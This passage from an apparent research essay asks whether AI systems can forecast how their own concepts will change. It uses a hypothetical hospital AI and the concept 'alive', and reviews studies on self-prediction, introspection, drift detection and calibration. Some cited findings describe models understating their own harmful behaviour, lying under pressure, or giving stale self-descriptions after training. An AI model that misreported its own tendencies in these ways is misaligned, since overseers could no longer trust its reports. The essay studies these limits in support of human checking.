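The last column gives regression coefficients, which are negative when people predict less change than others remember. The effect for personality is small, since whether someone was predicting or remembering explains about 2% of the variation in the answers (0.14² ≈ 0.02). Among people aged 50 and over, the effect shrank to −0.34 for values and −0.08 for preferences.

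The researchers also asked 170 people about concerts. Some said how much they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others said how much they would pay to see their favourite band from ten years ago play next week. The first group offered more, as if they expected their taste in music to last longer than it had before.

Predictors and reporters might have understood a word like "conscientious" differently, so in one follow-up study 613 people did both tasks, and the pattern was the same. But a person's own idea of conscientiousness can also change between 30 and 40. She might give herself five out of seven at both ages, but mean keeping promises the first time and answering emails the second, and the questionnaire would record no change. The study is therefore about changes that people can state in the concepts they already have, and it is only indirect evidence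 about how well they foresee changes in the concepts themselves.

### Expecting to change without expecting any particular change

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected that someone can show this "illusion" without making a mistake. In Berreby's account of the objection on Big Think, a person may expect to change a lot over ten years and still say "no" when asked whether her taste in food, music or hobbies will change.

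Suppose each of a person's five favourites has a 30% chance of changing, independently of the others. Her best guess about each is that it will stay the same, so the researchers would record a prediction of no changes. But she should expect 1.5 changes on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

The personality scores have the same problem. Let x be someone's score now and X her score in ten years. If she predicts her expected score, the study records |E(X) − x|, where E means the expected value. Older people remember changes that happened, and their average is closer to E|X − x|, which is never smaller than |E(X) − x|. If her score is equally likely to rise or fall by one point, the first quantity is 0 and the second is 1.

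Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated a different objection, that people reporting past changes might have exaggerated them. They looked at 3,808 other adults who had taken a personality test in the mid-1990s and again about ten years later. On a scale where 1 would mean no change, the agreement between the two tests was 0.52. The agreement was 0.51 between people's present and remembered personalities, and 0.65 between their present and predicted ones. This suggests the memories were about right and the predictions too stable. Ellenberg's point weakens this comparison too, because even a perfect forecaster's predictions would leave out the changes nobody could foresee, and so look more stable than the outcomes.

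According to Berreby, only one of the studies compared like with like. He seems to mean a follow-up in which 1,163 people said how much they had "changed as a person" over the last ten years, or would change over the next ten. Someone can answer that question without naming any particular change, and people still predicted less change than others remembered. So there probably is an effect, but the best evidence for it rests on memory. Jarrett (2013) complained about this in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*. Data from the 3,808 adults only partly address his complaint, because they were different people taking a different test. A better study would record people's predictions and measure the same people ten years later.

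doc.surf's *End of history illusion* mentions two explanations that Gilbert has suggested, that people find it hard to predict how they will change and that they are satisfied with who they are. A forecaster can correct for both without knowing how she will change. She can assume that she will change about as much in the next ten years as in the last ten, or slightly less, because older people reported less change. This is a forecast at the third level, and it needs no new concepts.

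### Predicting present behaviour

Experiments on language models have tested three abilities that are easy to confuse: predicting the model's current behaviour, predicting how a changed prompt would alter that behaviour, and describing a change after training. The hospital needs a fourth ability, forecasting a change before training. Still, a system that can't predict its current behaviour is unlikely to predict how it will behave after it has learned something.

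In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second word, without writing the answers out. Each model predicted its own answers better than a different model trained on the same records of those answers. They took this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a system has information about itself that an outside observer can't get.

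Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested nine models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used nine sets of tests, on topics such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. In one set, they measured how often a model gave up a correct exam answer in each subject when the user disagreed, then asked the model to estimate those rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the model's behaviour, and 0 would mean that they did not help predict it.

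| Information given | Asked about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (asked about AI agents in general) |
| The model's record in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 (another model reading the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 (asked about AI agents in general) |

More information improved the predictions, but a model had no apparent advantage in predicting itself. The average of what other models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own answers did, and the average of how other models behaved predicted it better still (0.53). Blandfort and Pawar also found that a model's answers correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27).

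Blandfort and Pawar showed that in most of the tests the models did have distinctive habits to know about. Other models' behaviour accounted for nearly all the predictable variation in which exam subjects were hard for a model, but for very little of the variation in how it followed policies while using tools. The newest models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had no detectable advantage. Their self-reports were only 0.02 better than the smaller models', though the margin of error was wide enough to allow a modest improvement.

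The one reliable effect of asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, was that they gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for harmful behaviours. A hospital might therefore get a more accurate answer by asking its system how often such systems make mistakes with a certain kind of patient than by asking how often it would make them itself.

### Training a model to predict itself

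Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own tendency to agree. After the training, they measured this tendency again and compared it with each model's new predictions.

| Model | Self-prediction before training | Self-prediction after training | Change in the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
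| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

All four models got better at predicting their own behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour. Llama changed the most, and Blandfort and Pawar say that it partly describes itself as it was before training. Its correlation of 0.93 doesn't contradict this, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall level. If a model's predictions were accurate and training then lowered all its rates by 20 points without changing the predictions, every prediction would be 20 points too high, but the correlation would stay the same.

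Training the hospital system to forecast its own concepts would raise the same problem, because the training could change those concepts. A developer could repeatedly measure the concepts and retrain the system until its forecasts matched the measurements, which is another search for a fixed point.

The models' new skill was also narrow. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's kind of training with 30,000 examples, and Llama's accuracy at predicting features of single answers rose from 46% to 74%. Always guessing the most common feature would have scored 43%. The same model's reports on its general tendencies barely improved, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model already computes something about its next answer while reading the prompt, so training only has to connect this to what it says, but that the model may not represent how often it does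 something across hundreds of prompts. If this hypothesis is right, a system could learn to say how it would classify a particular patient and still be unable to say how its concept of "alive" works in general.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

A prompt can change how a model sorts cases, so asking the model to predict how a different prompt would change its answers is a small-scale version of asking it to predict how its concepts will change.

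*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces nine such tasks and tests 18 models on them. In one task, the model predicts whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer. In another, it estimates how often a given feature would appear in its answers. The examples come from four collections of problems about mathematics, programming, safety and fairness.

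A model whose answers change only 5% of the time would score 95% by always predicting "no change". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor that uses only the frequency of each outcome, not the example itself. They call the difference "skill". The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147, where 0 means no better than the dummy.

Language models can fail to predict their own behavior even in simple cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved an arithmetic problem whose answer was 623, and both said that adding a misleading sentence to the prompt would make no difference. Adding it changed GPT-5.5's answer to 622 in nine out of ten trials, and Gemini's in all ten. In a programming task, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would use a certain kind of built-in function, because that was the standard way to solve the problem. That reasoning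 would be sensible for predicting what a typical programmer does, but Claude used such a function in only one of five attempts.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in answers to real users' prompts. An investigating model edited each prompt in several ways and measured which edits changed the behaviour. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program for picking random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts when the program's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b".

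Each investigation produced claims of the form "this edit would change the behaviour". The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. They then trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to judge such claims about themselves. Both improved substantially, including on kinds of prompt they had not seen in training.

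For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues gave the same transcripts and claims to Claude Opus 4.8 and scored each model by how often it ranked a true claim above a false one. The trained models scored within 0.03 of Opus on every set of investigations but did not clearly beat it. So a model can learn to predict how an edit will change its answers about as well as another capable model that has read the conversation.

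### Whether success needs privileged access

Zeng and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both used Binder's comparison between a model that predicts itself and a different model that predicts it. In Karvonen's version, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each trained on claims about themselves and on claims about the other. The outsider did as well as the insider in both cases. Zeng and colleagues also improved three families of models with training, but found that Qwen could explain Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. They did find an advantage for the insider in one task, with Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, so the question isn't closed. (Karvonen and colleagues cite Binder's paper as finding no privileged access, which is not how Zeng and colleagues or Blandfort and Pawar read it.)

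Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words or as a list of features. None helped an outside predictor. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour. But for claims where the edited part did cause the behaviour, one tool's descriptions included that causal link only 0.6% of the time.

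Outsiders can also improve with training. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained small forecasters to read a model's written reasoning and predict whether the model would give the same answer again, or how removing part of the input would change its answer. The forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text.

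These results remove one reason to ask the system for a forecast rather than a competent outsider. They also suggest that when a system forecasts a change in its concept of "alive", the forecast will mostly describe how AI systems in general would change.

### Describing a change after training

Models do better at recognising how training has already changed them. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of particular behaviour, such as making risky financial choices or writing insecure code. The examples never described the behaviour, but the models often could when asked about themselves afterwards. Some said, for instance, that they liked taking risks.

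*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a more direct method. Researchers make many variants of one model, each with different extra training. They train a small add-on, called an introspection adapter, that makes each variant answer questions such as "How did your behavior change after finetuning?" A correct answer might be that it became more likely to agree with the user's opinion. They then attach the same adapter to a variant it wasn't trained on. If the new variant describes its change correctly, the adapter has learned a general way to describe differences in weights.

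A hospital could use an adapter like this to check whether last month's goal report is still accurate. But the adapter works only on changes already in the weights, so it can't predict a change before training.

A model's explanations of its behaviour can also change along with that behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-8B learned to explain its answers to exam questions that contained hints. At each step of training, the researchers controlled what share of the explanations treated as correct matched the model's current behaviour. When the share was 70% or more, the model's explanations fitted its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. When it was 60% or less, they fitted neither.

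Suppose the hospital trains its system to explain its verdicts, and the concept of "alive" later changes for five patients in a thousand. The old explanations would still be right for the other 995, or 99.5%, which is far above 70%. That is encouraging, but the experiment measured average agreement, so a model could score well while still giving the old explanation for the five patients on ventilators.

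### Forecasting a change before training

Several groups have tried to predict the results of training before it ends or before it starts. None of the experiments in this section asked a model, before its own training, how its verdicts would change, though some came close.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) tries to predict unintended changes in behaviour from the training data. In one test on Qwen2.5-32B, checks for suspicious words or meanings in the data predicted a rate of 0% for the new behaviour. The paper's method predicted 23%, and the actual rate after training was 63%, so the method got the direction of the change right but only about a third of its size. For Gemma-3-12B, the method took 708 seconds on one processor and training took 7,371, so the method takes about a tenth as long as a trial run on a copy.

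*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for predicting how well a model will perform after training. The method uses a description of the data and the results of a short standard trial. Tested on more than 1,300 training runs of Qwen2.5-7B, it did better than extending the early results of each run. A developer can use it to decide which runs are worth paying for, but a performance score doesn't show which cases the trained model will treat differently. If only five in a thousand patients in the hospital's test set are ventilated, changing all five verdicts would move the score by at most half a percentage point.

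Both of these are outside methods. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asks language models for forecasts, but about other models' training, and only after that training has begun. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol saw the early part of a training run and predicted its final loss, a measure of error that falls as a model learns. The researchers also tried giving them more details, including how many times the model would go through its training data.

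The details made Claude Opus 5's predictions much worse on one group of runs. The typical fall in loss it predicted was 2.7 times as large as the real one, and it mentioned memorising or overfitting, which models often do when they see the same data repeatedly, in nearly all its explanations. On one run, the loss fell from 0.625 to 0.526. Claude Opus 5 predicted 0.535 from the curve alone but 0.210 with the details, while GPT-5.6 Sol's prediction improved from 0.589 to 0.529. A hospital system might make the same mistake about itself if it relied on what it had read about how models learn. It would need a record of real training runs to find out how strong the effects usually are.

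### Checking a forecast against a network's features

To score a forecast of conceptual change, researchers need to know what changed. They can compare a model's judgments before and after training. They can also examine its features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to particular properties of the input. Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at different stages of training, so researchers can follow a feature from one checkpoint to the next.

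*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) separates fast changes in behaviour from a slower drift in the features. Part of it is a calculation about a simplified model that reads an artificial language. The features are fixed, and they tell the model which hidden category h each text belongs to. Only the final layer, which turns features into answers, can learn. Write p(h) for how often the model now gives each answer in category h, and q(h) for how often that answer occurs in the new data. The first change in the scores that the model gives its answers is then proportional to:

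q(h) − p(h)

Suppose the hospital system has a category for unresponsive patients with a heartbeat. It now classifies 95% of them as alive, but only 40% of such patients in the new records count as alive. Training will push its "alive" score for this category down in proportion to the difference, 0.55. For ordinary patients the old and new figures are the same, so training won't push the score. A system given the new figures could calculate these differences before training and forecast where its verdicts would start to change.

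The system couldn't forecast every change with this calculation, which assumes that its features never change. If those features put two patients in the same category, the predicted verdicts for both have to change together.

Checkpoints could therefore show which kind of revision has happened. If a feature that separates patients by brain function appears during training, the system has gained a new distinction. If the feature was there from the start and only the verdicts changed, the system has used an old distinction in a new way, and could perhaps have predicted the change. Researchers already use tools called crosscoders to find which features two versions of a model share and which only one has. But someone still has to work out what each feature responds to, and the tests by Karvonen and colleagues show that a description of a feature may reveal little about its effects. Features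 are best used to explain a change already seen in the verdicts.

### How to test a forecast of a revised concept

An experiment on the hospital system could work like this:

1. Researchers write descriptions of 100 borderline patients and 100 ordinary ones, and keep them out of the training data.
2. They ask the system several times whether each patient is alive, whether her heart is beating, whether she breathes unaided, and who should have the ventilator.
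3. They tell the system what training is planned, and record the probability it gives that its verdict on each patient will change.
4. They train the system without showing the forecast to anyone who could alter the training.
5. They ask the same questions again in the same words.

The factual questions help distinguish changes in the system's concepts from changes in its beliefs. If the system changes its mind about whether a patient's heart is beating, it may only have misread her description the first time. If only its verdict changes, the change counts as a conceptual revision. The ventilator question tests whether the change affects what the system would do or only which word it uses.

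The researchers can then score the forecast by the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counting a changed verdict as 1 and an unchanged one as 0. Suppose 20 of the 100 borderline verdicts change:

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No verdict will change | 0.20 |
| Every verdict has a 20% chance of changing | 0.16 |
| A 60% chance for 25 patients and 5% for the rest | 0.107 |

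In the last row, 15 of the 25 verdicts change, as do 5 of the other 75. The second forecast gets the amount of change exactly right and would be excellent at the third level, but it doesn't show which patients to look at. Only the last forecast succeeds at all at the fourth level. To test the fifth, the researchers could ask the system to write down its future rule, have a doctor apply that rule to all 100 patients, and count how many of the doctor's verdicts match the trained system's.

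The system's forecasts could have a low error even without self-knowledge. Because of Blandfort and Pawar's results, the researchers should also give the same information to a different model, and ask the system about "an AI system like this one" instead of about itself. If those forecasts are just as accurate, the hospital can use any of them.

The training plan also has to include the right amount of detail. If the system is told only that it will train on a thousand doctors' decisions, it has to guess what the doctors decided as well as how it will respond, so a poor forecast might mean that it knows little about doctors. If it sees all the decisions, a good forecast is easier to interpret, but the system may start to sort patients as the doctors do just from reading the decisions.

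The researchers can check for this by asking the system two questions in the same conversation, "Is this patient alive?" and "What will you say after training?" If it answers "dead" to both, it has already made the change, at least until the conversation ends. If it answers "alive" and then "dead", and it does say "dead" after training, it forecast the new verdict while keeping the old concept, as the bus driver did in November.

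## What warnings a system could give in advance

Even if the hospital system can't forecast its new concept of "alive", it could tell the hospital when to stop relying on the old one. A pharmacist gives a similar warning when she tells a customer to throw away eye drops four weeks after opening them. The customer can follow that advice without knowing what might grow in the bottle.

Statements like this are advance warnings. An honest system could give at least five kinds:

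1. Assumptions: what has to stay true for its concept to work, such as "these three signs go together".
2. Triggers: observations after which the hospital should ask for the goal report again.
3. Borderline cases: patients on whom its verdict is unstable.
4. A probability that something missing from the report will matter.
5. A change report: a promise to disclose any revision when it happens, with the old and new verdicts on a fixed set of cases.

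None of these warnings is a content forecast. Assumptions and triggers belong to the second level, since they identify a concept and the conditions under which it may change. A trigger is an assumption restated so that a nurse can check it. A list of borderline cases comes close to the fourth level, but it only identifies patients whose verdicts might change. The probability puts a number on the first-level forecast that some concept may change, and the change report assumes only that forecast. If the system issues this report as promised, the hospital learns afterwards how many verdicts changed and which ones. Forecasts at the third and fourth levels would have provided that information beforehand.

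### The hospital system's full report

Until now the system's goal report has been a single sentence. With all five warnings, and some invented numbers, it might read like this before the hospital buys ventilators:

Suppose a medical AI's goal is to keep every patient alive, and it judges whether a patient is alive by heartbeat, breathing and responsiveness. In the 40,000 records it learned from, patients who died lost all three within minutes, so it has never had to choose between them. It could tell its operators this and ask them to request a new report if a patient loses one sign and keeps another for more than an hour, or if the hospital buys a machine that does the work of the heart or lungs. It could also say that it is unsure about a patient whose heart beats but who neither breathes unaided nor responds, and that it called her alive seven times when asked in ten different ways. It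 could estimate a 15% chance that something it hasn't mentioned will change its verdict on at least one kind of patient in the next five years. Finally, it could commit to judging the same 200 patient descriptions after every update and sending its operators the old and new verdicts side by side before it acts on any new one.

The system could write all of this without a concept of brain function. The three signs make eight combinations, and the six missing from its records are candidates for the list of borderline cases.

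Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, call the general problem model splintering. They argue that every concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of features that usually occur together, and that the concept stops working well when they no longer do. Their main example is also death. In their terms, naming an assumption means saying which features have to keep occurring together.

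### When the ventilators arrive

The trigger about machines would have given the earliest warning, on the day the hospital bought the ventilators. It would also have prompted the hospital to consult the system again about equipment that caused no trouble, and it would have missed changes that came from outside the hospital. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) reports that Kansas passed the first statute recognising brain death in 1970, at the request of a university's transplant programme. Nothing on the system's list would have prompted the hospital to ask again that year.

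The stated assumption would have failed visibly with the first patient who kept a heartbeat without breathing for herself. The hospital would then have known that "keep every patient alive" no longer determined what would happen to her, but not what to do instead. *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance* (Halsband, 2025) describes how ventilated patients without brain stem activity counted as dead by their breathing and brain activity but as alive by their hearts, which left clinicians and relatives disoriented. The warning would have given them more time to think about such cases.

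The borderline list describes this patient years in advance. But the system can list only differences it can detect, so it would have put all unresponsive patients on ventilators under one entry, whatever the state of their brains.

The 15% covers whatever the report leaves out, including the shortage of beds and the demand for organs, but the hospital can't use it to decide what to check. It is mainly useful for deciding how often to ask for a new report, and for that the hospital also needs some idea of how bad an unlisted surprise would be.

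The change report would have shown the revision itself. If five of the 200 descriptions were of ventilated patients, the hospital would have seen five verdicts change from "alive" to "dead". But this would have worked only if someone had thought to include such patients and the system had sent the report before reassigning a ventilator, as it had promised to do.

Heart surgery would have been harder for the system to allow for. *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* describes how heart-lung bypass machines keep a patient's blood circulating while her heart is stopped. During an operation on bypass, a patient may have no heartbeat, no breathing of her own and, because she is under anaesthetic, no response to anything. These three signs agree, and the system had seen that combination thousands of times, so it would confidently classify her as dead.

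The system relied on an unstated assumption that patients who lose all three signs don't get them back, and that assumption failed. Franklin and colleagues imagine a police AI that has the old concept of death and arrests heart transplant surgeons. The trigger about machines would have helped because it was broad enough to cover a danger the system hadn't predicted.

### Assumptions a system cannot state

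The bypass patient illustrates a serious objection to advance warnings, which is that the system may be unable to state the assumptions most likely to fail.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied this kind of failure in a simple video game. They trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and continued to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent ask a better-trained agent for help whenever it was unsure which move to make. This improved its results, but less than asking at random moments did. The agent mostly asked once it had reached the wall, after missing the coin.

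To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the new levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. One program used the screen image. It requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The other used only the agent's internal activity, and it requested help less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). The researchers conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't seem to represent the coin at all. Such an agent can't warn anyone that it is relying on the coin being on the right.

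The objection is correct about a system working alone, but people can often supply the missing assumption. Trinh and colleagues knew where the coin had been during training. A heart surgeon who read the hospital system's report could have told the staff that some patients with no heartbeat wake up the same afternoon. A hospital should therefore show the list of assumptions to people who know about cases that aren't in the records and ask them what is missing.

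### Warnings that fit every outcome

A longer list of warnings isn't always more useful. The system could truthfully add that it has never seen a patient treated on the Moon, or one with two hearts. A report that listed every kind of case the system hasn't seen would be no more useful than "my concepts may change", which is compatible with any outcome.

Researchers can test whether a warning is informative by comparing how often the system gives it before a revision with how often it gives it when no revision follows. If the two rates are equal, the warning is not evidence that a revision is coming.

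*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) deals with a similar problem in AI agents that ask for help. Each of its programming and database tasks has three to five obstacles, and the agent must ask a separate, specific question to get past each one. The score penalises needless questions as well as missed obstacles, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. Training agents on a version of this score improved both their questions and their results, so they can apparently learn some judgement about when to ask.

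A hospital could grade a list of assumptions in much the same way. Let P be the share of listed assumptions that turned out to matter, and R the share of those that mattered that were on the list. A common way to combine them is:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

If two assumptions mattered and the system listed four, including both of those, P is 0.5, R is 1 and the score is 0.67. If it listed a hundred, including both, P falls to 0.02 and the score to 0.04. The hospital has to wait to find out which assumptions mattered, but a system that keeps padding its lists will eventually have a poor record.

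### Detecting unfamiliar patients

Triggers are useful only if somebody notices them. For the three signs, a clerk could use a table of the eight combinations to flag any patient in one of the six empty rows. A system that reads doctors' notes and scans has no such table, so the hospital would need out-of-distribution detection, which is software that recognises when a patient is unlike those in the training data.

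Many methods treat an input as unfamiliar if the system's confidence in its classification is low. Researchers usually compare methods by setting each one to accept 95% of familiar inputs and then counting how many unfamiliar inputs it also accepts.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, tested 22 methods for detecting unfamiliar objects in photographs of almonds, wheat and other small objects falling through an industrial sorting machine. When the unfamiliar objects were also foods, the best method accepted 35.7% of them as familiar, and the standard method based on confidence accepted 68.8%. The best method also made some obvious mistakes, accepting 90.6% of the wood pellets in the almond test when used with one type of network.

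Error rates from a sorting machine may not carry over to a hospital, but they give an idea of the workload. Take 1,000 patients, five of them on ventilators and new to the system:

| Familiar patients accepted | Unfamiliar patients accepted | Ventilated patients flagged | Ordinary patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 35.7% | about 3 of 5 | about 50 of 995 |
| 99% | 54.6% | about 2 of 5 | about 10 of 995 |

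At the first setting, staff would check about 53 patients to find three who were new. At the stricter setting, they would check about 12 but miss more than half of the patients they were looking for.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better engineering won't fully solve this. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns whatever features separate them, so it may confidently classify an aeroplane as a dog if the aeroplane happens to have the features it learned for dogs. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A method that measured how far each picture was from the familiar ones scored 0.537 at detecting the dogs, where 0.5 is chance. They also tested a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. Methods based on its confidence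 accepted as familiar at least 92% of the examples from two unfamiliar collections.

For the same reason, the system could easily fail to flag the ventilated patient as unlike anyone in its records. In every record, a beating heart went with the verdict "alive", so the system may be very confident that she is alive.

A developer could instead add a third category, "something else", and train the system on examples of it. Li and colleagues found that this works only when the new cases resemble those examples. The hospital would therefore have to think of the ventilated patient in advance, and if it did, it could simply put her on the borderline list.

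### Detecting a change in the verdicts

Detecting unfamiliar patients would help when the ventilators arrive, but not when the Harvard committee changes the definition of death, because by then ventilated patients are familiar and only the doctors' judgments about whether they are dead change.

Researchers who study changing data distinguish virtual drift from real drift. Let X be a patient's condition and Y the doctors' verdict. Virtual drift is a change in P(X), the mix of patients. Real drift is a change in P(Y | X), the verdict on patients in a given condition, and is the closest thing in this field to a conceptual revision. According to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), software can detect virtual drift from the inputs alone but typically needs the verdicts to detect real drift.

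Monitoring inputs works in practice. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services used to predict which patients would need hospital care. In mid-2023, its monitoring software detected a shift in the results of a blood test. Investigators traced the shift to a new testing kit that Clalit had introduced in March, rather than to a change in the patients' blood.

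Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, compared several detectors on streams of mostly artificial data, some with a change halfway through and some without:

| Detector | What it monitors | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | inputs | 0% | 100% of real drifts |
| ADWIN | the model's errors | 18% | 60% for one type of real drift |
| DDM | the model's errors | 65% | 5% |
| Oda's detector | inputs and verdicts | 0% | 0% |

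The perfect scores in the last row come from 40 runs by the method's inventor, and Oda puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 9%. The detector took about 1,300 cases to flag real drift, and delaying the correct verdicts by 1,000 cases delayed the alarm by the same amount. If a hospital waits months for doctors to agree on difficult patients, its system may keep using the old concept for months.

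Oda's detector can also report that two periods are too different to compare. The hospital has this problem when the first ventilated patients arrive, because its old records contain no verdicts on such patients. Nobody can tell from those records whether the doctors have changed their concept or are applying it to such patients for the first time. Oda recommends collecting more data, which for the hospital means asking doctors about the new patients.

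Changes that affect only rare patients are also hard to detect, because new verdicts on five patients in a thousand barely change the system's overall error rate. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that average performance can hide a decline in particular groups of patients. Among ventilated patients alone, the error rate could go from 0% to 100%. The hospital can therefore also use the borderline list to identify patients to monitor separately.

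### Disagreement among trained models

A developer can look for borderline cases by training ten systems on the same records and checking which patients they classify differently. If the systems have learned different concepts of "alive", their classifications will differ for patients whose status the records don't settle.

They may all learn the same concept, however, because a network tends to rely on the simplest pattern that works. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes a way to avoid this by training several models together so that they tend to fit the familiar data in different ways. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) instead searches directly for the smallest change to an observed history on which two models disagree. For the hospital, that change might be putting the same patient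 on a ventilator, which is the case it needs on its list.

Disagreement between models can also give a warning about new patients before anyone knows the correct classifications. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) tests a method in which a second model learns to disagree as much as possible with the one in use, but only on the new patients. If it disagrees much more often than it would on patients like the old ones, the old data probably don't determine how to classify the new ones. The researchers tried the method on heart disease records with as few as ten new patients at a time.

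Agreement between models is much less reassuring. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

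*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87% for models that failed the same question. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, so minority votes were often worth checking.

When the only possible verdicts are "alive" and "dead", two systems that are both wrong about a patient always agree. The hospital therefore needs to know how often systems are wrong about the same patients. If they all learned from records made before ventilators, they may nearly always be wrong together about the patients the hospital is most worried about.

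The same problem affects the 15% in the goal report. If the hospital asked several models and averaged their answers, random errors would partly cancel out, but errors that the models share would mostly remain. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimation questions and found that they tended to be wrong about the same questions in the same direction. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme answers.

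### Scoring the probabilities

Nobody can tell from one revision whether 15% was a good estimate, so the hospital has to judge the system's probabilities over many occasions. For example, it could ask before each update, "How likely is it that any of your 200 verdicts will change?" It can then work out the average squared error, as in the experiment on borderline patients. Forecasters call this the Brier score, and lower scores are better.

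Suppose the developer updates the system ten times, and three of the updates change a verdict:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100% before every update | 0.70 |
| 0% before every update | 0.30 |
| 50% before every update | 0.25 |
| 30% before every update | 0.21 |
| 70% before three updates, 10% before the other seven | 0.154 |

In the last row, two of the three updates with a 70% forecast changed a verdict, as did one of the seven with a 10% forecast. The squared errors add up to 2 × 0.09 + 0.49 + 0.81 + 6 × 0.01 = 1.54, an average of 0.154 per update. A system that always gives the same alarming forecast scores worst, so the Brier score penalises indiscriminate warnings.

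It also gives the system no reason to shade its estimates. If the system's credence in a change is p and it announces q, the score it should expect is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The system can't reduce the first term by changing the probability it announces. The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the system does best by announcing the probability it actually assigns. If it assigns 30% but announces 50% to be safe, its expected score is 0.25 instead of 0.21.

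Triggers need a deadline before anyone can score them. If a revision follows nine years after the system names a trigger, a lucky guess could pass for a correct forecast. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) makes the same point about drift detectors, whose testers must decide in advance how close to a change an alarm has to be to count. Cerqueira and colleagues let the window for a valid alarm open before the change, because an outside event may cause the change and be detectable earlier. Buying ventilators is such an event. The hospital might count a trigger as correct if a revision follows within five years, and as a false alarm otherwise.

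Ten updates are still too few to judge a system by. For a more reliable score, an evaluator could ask about a hundred concepts instead of one, or pool results from many hospitals that use the same system. Revisions as large as the Harvard committee's are rare, so the system's record will consist mostly of smaller ones, and a system could forecast those well but still fail to forecast the next large one.

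### A sincere report of stability can be wrong

A system may honestly report that its concept of "alive" is stable and still be wrong, because an honest report only has to match what the system believes. Language models have so far been poor at predicting even their present behaviour.

A good record isn't much protection either. Suppose each update has a 10% chance of changing the concept, and the system always predicts that nothing will change. It has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being right ten times in a row. The hospital would then see a perfect Brier score of 0 and might reasonably start to trust the system.

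For this reason the hospital shouldn't rely on the system to decide when it needs checking. The change report is the best safeguard, provided the hospital runs the comparison itself after every update, including updates the system predicted would make no difference. If the developer already has the data for the next update, a trial run on a copy of the system can reveal some of the changes beforehand.

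### Vagueness and evasion

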